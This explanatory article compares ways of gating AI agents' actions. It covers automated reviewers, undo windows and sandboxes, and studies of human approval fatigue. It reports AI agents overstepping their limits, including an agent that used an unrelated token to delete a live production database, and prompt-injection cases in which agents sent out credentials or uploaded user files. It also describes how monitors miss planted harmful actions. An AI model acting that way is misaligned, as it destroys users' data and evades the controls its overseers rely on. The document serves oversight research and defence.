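After the safety company Apollo Research tested the reviewer with planted harmful actions, Anthropic also gave it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of planted actions the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed those actions to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

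### Harm in flagged sessions

How worrying a 17% miss rate is depends on how many of the same actions people would have approved. Anthropic has published two comparisons. In one, an experiment, auto mode blocked far more planted dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. The other used real sessions from May and June 2026.

Anthropic studied sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the ten-point severity scale, a 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live company database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity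 level Anthropic tested.

The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so the result could differ across all sessions. If the safety systems flagged one in a hundred sessions of each kind, auto mode would have the lower overall rate of harm. But if they flagged one in a hundred manual sessions and three in a hundred auto mode sessions, flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm would make up 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Auto mode has the higher rate once its sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones. This is plausible because agents in auto mode work longer without stopping, and a longer session contains more actions that might trigger a flag.

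Users also chose their own mode. Some developers leave auto mode when they work on live systems, which would make the work in manual sessions more dangerous and make auto mode look better than it is.

If the grading model reads consent too broadly, as the reviewer does, it will record some unauthorised harm as something the user asked for. The count would then omit those cases, which are the sort that auto mode tends to miss. This does not show that manual approval is safer. The result is useful evidence that real users approve serious mistakes, but it gives only a rough idea of how much auto mode helps.

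### OpenAI's Auto-review

In Codex, the sandbox mostly determines which actions need approval. The agent works freely inside it and asks for approval to go further, for instance to use the internet or edit a file elsewhere on the computer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as changing who reviews these requests without giving the agent new permissions. A second agent decides instead of the user and gives its reasons.

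OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's. It usually receives the agent's visible messages and the results of earlier commands, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything. It could therefore check where job number 123 came from. The disadvantage is that it also receives the agent's explanation of why the action is fine, which Anthropic deliberately leaves out.

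After a refusal, Codex tells the agent to find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. It halts the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees can approve the exact action for one retry. Auto-review then reviews the action again, taking the user's approval into account, but can still refuse if company policy forbids the action.

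Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on requests that OpenAI staff had already approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% may be false alarms, or may include requests that staff were wrong to approve. Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overstepping and missed the other 9.7%. Auto mode missed 17%, but these results don't show that Auto-review is better, because OpenAI constructed its test cases and Anthropic collected its cases from real work. Real overstepping is probably harder to recognise, since the agent is usually following a plausible reading of what the user wanted.

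These figures date from April 2026, when the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 with a low reasoning setting. OpenAI released a new version in the summer. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), a Chinese-language guide from September, describes the feature in the ChatGPT desktop app under the name "Approve for me". Users have to switch it on, and OpenAI still suggests starting most tasks with requests sent to the user. Anthropic has gone further. By November, auto mode was the standard setting for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, with the newer Claude Sonnet 5 as the usual reviewer.

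Both companies are extending the idea beyond programming. Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its main individual and team plans. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), the company's always-on agents, called "dots", work across a person's apps and get a separate check before they act.

### If both models make the same mistake

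By default, both products use a reviewer model from the company that made the agent. The two models have probably learned from much of the same data, so the reviewer may accept an action for the same bad reason that led the agent to propose it. The typical miss in auto mode looks much like this, as when both the agent and the reviewer took "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push.

Trębacz and colleagues reply that the two models have different jobs. The agent is working to finish a task, so it may treat the need for approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations for the same purpose, so that the reviewer assesses the command independently.

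There is some evidence that this works. Anthropic tested a reviewer model on 52 real mistakes made by its own agents, and the reviewer refused about 83% of them. That figure should already reflect any blind spots the two models shared at the time. But the test can't include mistakes that nobody noticed, and those are the ones a shared blind spot would most likely produce.

A company can reduce the risk with fixed rules that don't rely on any model's judgement. Engineers at Nuro, for example, block the most dangerous commands outright, including ones that delete a folder and everything in it. A reviewer model from a different company might also catch more, but it would still have to infer what the user meant by "clean up", which the user already knows.

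### Who answers for an error

The main argument for having people decide was that nobody can discipline an automated reviewer. Supporters of automated review mostly answer that responsibility stays with whoever runs the agent. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". The Claude Code team has a similar principle for code that agents write. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) gives it as "You land it, you own it", where landing code means adding it to the shared version.

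That principle fits code better than it fits actions. Someone who merges a code change chooses to do so and can read it first, but under auto mode nobody chooses the particular command that deletes a branch. The user only chose to let the agent work that way, perhaps hours earlier. If the shop's automated reviewer approves a $180 refund to a fraudster, the manager who installed it can answer for choosing it and for its rules, but not for why that refund looked honest.

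Good records would help the manager find out. Codex keeps transcripts of its reviews by default, and its reviewer gives a reason for each decision. In auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March, most approvals came from the first check, which answers without reasoning, so the manager would have no explanation of them to read. A company that needs to justify individual payments would have to ask for reasons for approvals as well as refusals, which would make reviews slower and more expensive.

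### High-stakes infrastructure

Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode for everything. It said the March version did not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and when it made auto mode the default in August, it still advised users to personally review important changes to live systems. On some websites, the agent in its Chrome extension must get a person's approval for every action.

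Many users make a similar distinction. Kunsman turns off auto mode when he works on Gusto's live infrastructure and checks each command himself. Zhou does the same before his agent sends comments on a colleague's code. About 10% of sessions at Gusto included a refusal, which suggests the reviewer intervenes fairly often, but Kunsman still wants to see commands that could cause a catastrophe.

Supporters can reply that a tired person may miss more than the automated reviewer does, even on infrastructure. That is a fair objection if the person faces hundreds of requests, but with only a few, the extra review is usually worth its cost. Suppose one command in a thousand is harmful, the automated reviewer misses 17% of harmful commands, and a careful engineer would miss 5%. If a harmful command costs $100,000, the expected loss per command is $17 with the automated reviewer and $5 with the engineer.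 Two minutes of an engineer's time at $90 an hour costs $3, so the review saves an average of $9 per command. If a harmful command costs only $500, the same $3 review prevents about six cents of expected damage.

Software projects are beginning to divide code review in this way. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, now lets an AI reviewer approve some changes from its own maintainers. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes PyTorch's system as an open-source version of one at Meta, which accepts low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a language model review, while people review the risky ones.

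Dividing the work by risk requires someone to identify the dangerous actions beforehand, which can be difficult. The command that deletes a test database may differ by one word from the one that deletes the real database. Anthropic says its agents sometimes make the honest mistake of treating a shared resource as one that exists only for testing. If an agent made that mistake, a gate that relied on its description would treat a high-stakes action as routine.

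## The view that fewer actions should be held

If dangerous actions are hard to identify beforehand, a company can instead try to make most mistakes easy to undo. Agents then work freely wherever someone can reverse what they do, and the gate holds only actions whose effects nobody can reverse. On this view, a long queue shows that the gate is holding the wrong actions.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. The figure doesn't show whether the actions were safe or the users had stopped reading, but most of the prompts achieved little in either case. A prompt is worth the interruption only if the person might refuse, and if refusing is much easier than fixing the result later.

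### Five ways to shorten the queue

A sandbox removes the need to approve actions that can't affect anything outside it. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code, which lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder but blocks the network by default, cut permission prompts by 84%. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend nesting several limits, from the sandbox out to a cap on spending. Finding the tightest limits that still let the agent do its job is hard, and an agent that is often blocked will keep requesting permission to exceed them.

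With staged changes, the agent works on a copy, and the original stays unchanged until someone accepts the result. Forty approval requests during a task can become one review at the end, though one approval may not safely cover forty changes.

An undo window delays when an action becomes final. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*, the agent was working on a test system when it hit a login problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the data with a single request.

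The database was on Railway, a cloud hosting service. Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that people who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour window to programs. Deletions under this arrangement don't need approval in advance, but someone has to notice a mistake within two days to reverse it.

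Fixed limits on scope or spending don't require anyone to make a decision. The PocketOS token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway offers narrower ones. A token for the test system alone could not have deleted the live database. The shop's $50 refund rule is a similar limit, but it also needs a daily cap. An agent tricked into paying a thousand $20 refunds would cost the shop $20,000 without any of them being held. A cap of $500 a day would limit that day's loss to $500.

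People can also review actions after they run, when no agent or customer is waiting. The shop could check a tenth of yesterday's small refunds on a quiet morning. This catches only mistakes that leave a trace. Anthropic warns that when hidden instructions lead an agent to send data out, the log may contain only a successful, authorised request.

### Sorting ten ordinary actions

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes of action, each with a default policy:

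| Class | Default policy |
|---|---|
| No effect | Act |
| Restorable exactly | Act, then notify the user |
| Compensable at a known cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Never act without approval |

Proponents of holding fewer actions say the state before an action can be restored exactly only if the system saved it, the agent has the authority to put it back, and no outsider has seen the change.

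Huang and Zhou would also consider how much damage a mistake could do. Using both questions, the shop might sort its agents' work like this:

| Action | Can the shop reverse it? | Stakes | Held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to reverse | Low | No |
| Rewrite a draft product description | Yes, from the saved version | Low | No |
| Delete a test database | Yes, for 48 hours | Low | No |
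| Order $60 of packing tape | Yes, for a $5 fee | Low | No, within a budget |
| Tell a customer the opening hours | No | Low | No |
| Refund $20 | Probably not | Low | No, within a daily cap |
| Halve a grinder's price on the website | The price, but not sales already made | Medium | Yes |
| Refund $180 | Probably not | Medium | Yes |
| Email all 40,000 customers | No | High | Yes |
| Give a contractor access to customer records | The access, but not what they have read | High | Yes |

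Waghmare and Sufi count any message intended for an outsider as irreversible, so a queue based on reversibility alone would hold even a reply that gives the opening hours. A support agent would then need approval for every reply. Waghmare and Sufi don't suggest using their reversibility classes alone, and say that severity needs a separate assessment.

Sorting actions doesn't necessarily shorten the queue, either. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of harmless tasks from tests based on office work and customer service. Their gate would have required approval 1,904 times, slightly more than the 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes. Letting file changes through when the system had saved a copy removed just one request.

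A rule that held only high-severity actions would have held 1,087 actions. But in 29 runs where an attack succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible, that rule stopped only 9 of those actions. The read/write rule stopped 18, and the reversibility gate stopped all 29. The gate's advantage came entirely from treating web retrieval, which many people would class as harmless reading, as a way for data to leak.

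### What 290 reports show about agents and files

Undoing mistakes ought to work best with files. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, first released in April, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. The reports came from GitHub issues, where users report software problems (205), social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (11). Of these reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated harm.

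The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to settle their categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and they reviewed its output.

User review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, often by switching on "YOLO mode", which approves everything. In 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt contained too little information for the user to decide. For instance, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

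Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to approve everything, which supports asking less often. But the 80 reports can't show how dangerous automatic approval is, because nobody counted the sessions in which it caused no trouble, which people rarely post about. Poor review was also the least common of the three broad causes. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and weaknesses in the software that runs its commands contributed to 218.

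Better undo features could have helped in many cases. Where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 31% of cases were easy to fix, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved some permanent loss. Most users who noticed the harm did so immediately, which suggests that undo windows could help, though harm that nobody notices rarely gets reported.

The researchers built YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between the agent and the user's files. When the agent changes or deletes something, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. After each command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can go back if the result looks wrong. At the end, the user reviews the net changes and accepts or discards them, which the agent can't do.

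Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a protected file. The prompt names the file instead of showing a long command, and the user's answer can apply to that file from then on. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly did damage. In one, a formatting tool also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, including one where a deployment script deleted the source code, it accepted the changes as part of the job, but the original files were safe until the user's review.

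On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed an answer from the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about as often either way. Codex, using its sandbox, also averaged 0.4. The count covers only the times the agent couldn't continue without an answer, so it seems to leave out the final review. A program played the user throughout, so the tests show that YoloFS preserves the chance to reject a bad change, but not how often a person would spot the missing source code in a long list.

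### From approving to interrupting

Someone who stops approving each action can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops) among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic concluded that experienced users were moving from approving actions to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed.

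The pattern fits that explanation, but it also fits others. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that Claude Code's default at the time pushed newcomers towards manual approval. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of these interruptions may have prevented harm, but the study includes no count of the harmful actions users stopped in time.

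Human oversight also seems to decrease as tasks get more complex. In data from businesses and developers using Anthropic's models in their own software, people were involved to some degree in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

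A person watching the PocketOS agent would have had nine seconds to understand what it was doing and stop it. Anthropic's later article on containment calls watching fallible because users must be technical and attentive enough to notice an agent going off course, which gets harder with several agents. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani says the typical developer hands over a bounded task and stays nearby, mostly uninvolved. That is sensible if finding a mistake an hour later does little harm, so interruption works best when actions can also be undone.

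### Messages, payments and leaked data

A system can delay an outgoing effect that it can't reverse. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps an agent's local changes in a private copy and its outgoing messages in an outbox until the whole task passes a check. In the paper's main example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but together they could leak the key.

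Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows that the researchers constructed. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14 and detected another 5 only after they had taken effect. Once Cordon releases a message, though, it can only keep a record and help make amends. Holding messages in an outbox is also awkward when the next step depends on a reply. For example, an agent can't compare suppliers' prices until its enquiries go out.

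The shop could wait a day before paying each refund, giving staff an undo window in which to cancel suspicious ones without having to approve the rest. But every honest customer would wait a day, whereas a gate delays only the refunds it holds.

Data leaks are even harder to undo, because a company can replace a stolen password but can't take back a customer's address once a stranger has it. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included instructions to send out the employee's cloud login details. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user and looked normal, Anthropic's answer was to keep such details out of the agent's reach and restrict where it can send data.

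Even those restrictions can leave a gap. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact Anthropic's own service because it needed to. An outside report showed that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic then blocked requests that used credentials other than the user's.

### Reversals that cost too much

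Some actions can be undone in principle but would be prohibitively expensive to undo in practice. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts these as irreversible, so the classification depends on the cost of undoing the action. Suppose restoring a deleted folder takes an engineer three hours at $90 an hour, or $270, and a two-minute review costs $3. If one deletion in 200 is a mistake, the expected repair cost is $1.35 per deletion, so asking first isn't worth it. If one in 50 is a mistake, the expected cost rises to $5.40, and a careful review is worth the $3.

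Undoing an action can do more harm as time passes. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file after a colleague had also edited it, the colleague's work was lost in every test. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left the decision to a person when they affected the same line. *POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps before an action runs, so a reviewer can see whether the promised undo is realistic.

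### Whether few enough actions remain

Supporters can accept all these exceptions and still argue that irreversible actions are rare enough for people to review each one properly. Anthropic's autonomy study classified only 0.8% of about 998,000 tool calls as irreversible. At that rate, a company whose agents make 10,000 calls a day would hold 80, and a reviewer who spent two minutes on each could decide them all in under three hours.

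The result was very different for the replayed office and customer service tasks, where Waghmare and Sufi's gate would have held about 22% of the agent's calls for approval. That is roughly 2,200 in 10,000, which would take more than 70 hours to review. Their gate also holds actions that someone could reverse with effort, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing. The kind of work probably matters too, because software engineering made up nearly half of Anthropic's sample, and coding agents make many small edits for every message they send.

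The reply is therefore plausible for coding but doubtful for the shop, where most of the job is refunds and messages. To test it, the shop would need to record how many actions of each class its agents propose per hour, how long a proper review takes, and how many planted errors reviewers catch at that pace. It would also need to record the harm from mistakes among the actions it let through, including failed reversals and damage found too late to undo. The fairest test would randomly assign similar work to a gate that holds every change or to one that holds only serious, irreversible changes, then compare total harm and delay.

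## Do people clearing long queues still catch harmful actions?

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that compared people with its automated reviewer on the same dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and had them answer an agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

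The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode refused 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. This kind of decline in attention after many similar requests is called approval fatigue.

Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

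| | Auto mode refused | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal by either the tester or auto mode were enough to block a command, 943 commands, or 89.6%, would have been stopped. Adding a person to auto mode would have raised the catch rate by only about half a percentage point. If the testers' misses were unrelated to auto mode's, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They caught 6, so the commands it missed were probably harder for people to spot too. But the testers had to answer every prompt, and someone who saw only a few doubtful actions might read them more carefully and catch more than 6.

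The 13.6% is hard to apply elsewhere because the testers weren't working on their own projects. A developer who approves a command that wipes a database may lose months of work, but a tester in a disposable environment loses nothing, and may have judged that the command could do no harm there. Other features of the design should have made the task easier, since the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what.

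The fall from 17% to 5% is more informative, because the stakes were equally low throughout the session. But Anthropic didn't report how many testers saw the command late, or whether the vendor randomized when it appeared. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start, in which case fatigue doesn't explain all of the fall.

### What a high approval rate leaves out

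Anthropic also reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and took this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. Neither this rate nor the 93% in Anthropic's article on containment shows whether users click by reflex.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 prompts are for harmful actions. One reviewer refuses all 10, along with 290 harmless actions that seem unnecessary. Another refuses 300 prompts at random and catches an average of 0.3 harmful actions. Both approve 97% of prompts, while a reviewer who made no mistakes would approve 99.9%.

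A company needs to know the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that reviewers refuse, but it can't calculate this without knowing which actions were harmful. Anthropic's comparison with the plans that Claude presents is a little more persuasive. Users reject those plans far more often, which suggests that people do object when they have something substantial to read. A rising approval rate is also ambiguous, because the agent may have improved.

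### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents for public GitHub projects. The data covered about seven months of 2025. They put each person's reviews in chronological order, divided them into tenths, and pooled each tenth across all reviewers.

| Measure | First tenth | Last tenth |
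|---|---|---|
| Changes approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested a revision | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The median time between an agent submitting a change and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each reviewer's history to 13.5 hours in the second. That time includes waiting in the queue, so it doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading.

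Yu and colleagues considered three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was usually sound, and so had good reason to trust it. They may have had too much work, let changes wait, and eventually approved them to clear the backlog. Or they may have started approving changes out of habit and inspecting them less.

In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Reviewers therefore weren't becoming more lenient in general. This is also some evidence against workload as the cause, because an overloaded reviewer would presumably rush everything. Changes that had waited longer weren't clearly more likely to be approved either, although the longer waits do suggest that backlogs were growing.

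Separating earned trust from habit is much harder, because both would affect only reviews of agents' code. Yu and colleagues lean towards habit because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more but keep inspecting just as closely. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because comments mostly point out problems, so even a careful reviewer would write fewer of them on better code. The agents received updates during the year, which may have improved their code, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality directly. Data on bugs found later in approved changes would help to separate the two explanations.

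People still withheld approval more than half the time in the last tenth of their reviews, and 28% of reviewers became less likely to approve actions over the period, so this is not yet rubber-stamping.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on with another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Someone in that position could reasonably conclude that refusing achieves little.

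### Harm that people miss in a short queue

Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue can't be the only cause. Two experiments with short queues give some idea of the other causes.

For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond anything the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who decided every action individually refused 59.6% of these unrequested actions. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

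Some approvals were probably sincere. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which does little harm. It is harder to explain the 12 who let it read the user's private messages, or the 7 who let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Another 44 participants had an AI model approve the routine actions, so they saw only 10 requests, including all 7 extras. They refused 53.9% of the extras, a slightly smaller share than the people who saw 18 requests, so shortening an already short queue did not raise the refusal rate.

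Poor information is a likelier cause. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. A reviewer who sees only this last request, with its approved recipient and ordinary file name, cannot tell that it breaks the user's rule.

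Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided the volunteers equally among four versions of the approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
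| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts better may have helped further, but with 20 volunteers per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

The best screen more than halved the unsafe approvals but doubled the time per decision, which is a serious drawback in a busy queue. A reviewer could decide roughly 220 requests an hour with the short description and 108 with the best screen. If 150 requests arrived each hour, handling them would take about 68% of one reviewer's time with the short description and 139% with the best screen. Reviewers under that pressure would probably stop reading the extra information.

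### Alert fatigue in hospitals and security teams

Hospitals have decades of experience with a similar problem. When a doctor orders a drug that might interact badly with another, the software shows a warning, and the doctor can change the order or override the warning, which is much like approving a held action. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research that found override rates between 49% and 96%. Many of those overrides were right because the warning didn't matter for that patient, just as many of the approvals in the 97% figure were right.

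Ancker and colleagues studied why clinicians stop responding to alerts. They analysed about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug warnings shown to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City between 2010 and mid-2013. If overload was the cause, acceptance should fall when clinicians had more work or more alerts. If clinicians were becoming desensitised, acceptance of a new alert should start high and then decline.

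Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, so about half as likely with two more. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no detectable difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings, so that rate had little room to fall.

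These comparisons between clinicians are observational, and those who got more reminders may have differed in other ways. Still, the results suggest that the length of the working day may matter less than how many requests arrive together and how many of them the reviewer has seen before. A developer who repeatedly approves the same test command is in a similar position to a doctor who dismisses the same reminder at every visit.

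Other research is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. They also cite a study of alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, clinicians quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. A permission prompt in the middle of a coding task is similarly badly timed.

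People don't always become less attentive to warnings over time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Prescribers accepted 60% of these warnings in 2020, 66% in 2022 and 60% in 2024. There were only 2,361 warnings in five years, and each was based on the patient's own test results, so it usually gave the prescriber new information.

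Security teams face far larger numbers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected four years of alerts from a single security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network for intruders. There were 115 million alerts, or about 79,000 a day.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. In the interviews, most of the so-called false alarms were correct detections of something the organisation had a good reason to allow, such as an outdated version of Java that an old system still needed.

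Many held agent actions are probably detected correctly but wanted by the user. For example, a gate may stop an agent from deleting a folder that the user asked it to delete. A more accurate detector wouldn't prevent these holds, because preventing them requires information about what the user wanted.

Alahmadi and colleagues describe what can happen when staff come to doubt their alarms. In 2013, security software at the American retailer Target detected malware that attackers were using to steal customers' card details. A team in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Target's staff had also switched off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. It is plausible that nobody acted because too many false alarms had made staff sceptical, though one case can't establish that.

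### Whether fewer requests restore attention

Removing pointless alerts should help if their number is the problem. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, describes an academic medical centre whose staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre redesigned the system, cut alerts by 75%, and found that clinicians accepted the new version better.

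Such results are encouraging, but a higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that staff are paying more attention. Suppose staff see 100 alerts, accept the 8 that matter and override the rest. If the hospital removes 75 of the useless ones, the acceptance rate rises from 8% to 32%, although nobody is paying any more attention. To show that attention had recovered, the hospital would have to compare responses to the same important alerts before and after the change.

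The hospital in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) ranked its alerts by severity. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. The mandatory alerts covered the most serious problems and were presumably the hardest to get past, so their success may have little to do with attention. The 52,146 reminders stopped only 517 prescriptions. Unless those 517 were unusually dangerous, the hospital could drop most of its reminders and lose very little.

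*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, says hospitals have tried remedies like these only at single sites. It also describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance than those who got fewer than 10, though the finding relied partly on the nurses' own accounts.

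Even less evidence supports rotating reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks and monitoring for approvals that look careless. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers, and having a second person check long runs of approvals. Both proposals are sensible, but neither group tested its own.

### A model in which more review is less safe

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, asks what would follow if reviewers tire as requests pile up. In this model, the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on how many requests they have already had:

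r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

ℓ is the number of requests so far, and C is the number a person can review before their attention starts to decline. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The chance of catching one then drops by two percentage points with each request, to 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onward.

Turan applied the formula to 125 coding-agent actions, 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or refusal. An AI model scored each action's risk. Actions above a chosen score went to the reviewer, and the rest ran without review. With C at 25, sending everything to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous actions through. The best policy sent 64% of all actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

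Turan assumed that reviewers tire and did not measure it. He says that the result follows from this assumption and that only a study of real reviewers could establish the actual curve. Anthropic's testers did get worse with more prompts, but they started at about 17%, far below the 100% in the formula. The model also gives the reviewer no breaks, and two-thirds of its actions are dangerous, whereas nearly all actions in most real queues are harmless.

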